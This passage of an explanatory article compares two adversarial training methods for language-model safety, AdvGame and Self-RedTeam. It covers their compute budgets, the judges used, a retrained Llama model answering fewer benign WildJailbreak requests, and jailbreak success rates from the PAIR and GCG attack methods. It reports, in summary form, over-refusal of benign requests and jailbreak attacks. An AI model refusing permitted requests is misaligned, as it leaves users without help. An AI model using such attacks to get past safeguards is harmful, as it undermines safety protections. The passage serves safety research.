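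AdvGame also had much more computing power. Its runs could use 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours (768 GPU-hours), while Liu and colleagues report using four GPUs of the same type for 2 to 4 hours (8 to 16 GPU-hours). AdvGame's judges were several times larger than Self-RedTeam's usual classifier.

The Llama comparison has a further problem, because Paulus and colleagues trained the Self-RedTeam model themselves, whereas for Qwen they used the published one. Their Llama model answered 72.8 per cent of the benign requests in WildJailbreak, while the one Liu and colleagues trained answered 93.6 per cent. The two teams used different judges, which may explain some of the gap, but the retrained model may also be a poor example of the method.

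They also attacked the finished Qwen models with methods that adapt to the defender, which is closer to the fresh-adversary test than using a fixed list of prompts. PAIR, which uses a language model to repeatedly revise readable requests, succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time against AdvGame and 37.2 per cent against Self-RedTeam. GCG, which uses access to the model's internals to search for text that need not be readable, succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time against AdvGame and 23.4 per cent against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's large advantage therefore appeared only against attacks in ordinary language, which its attacker had learned to write.
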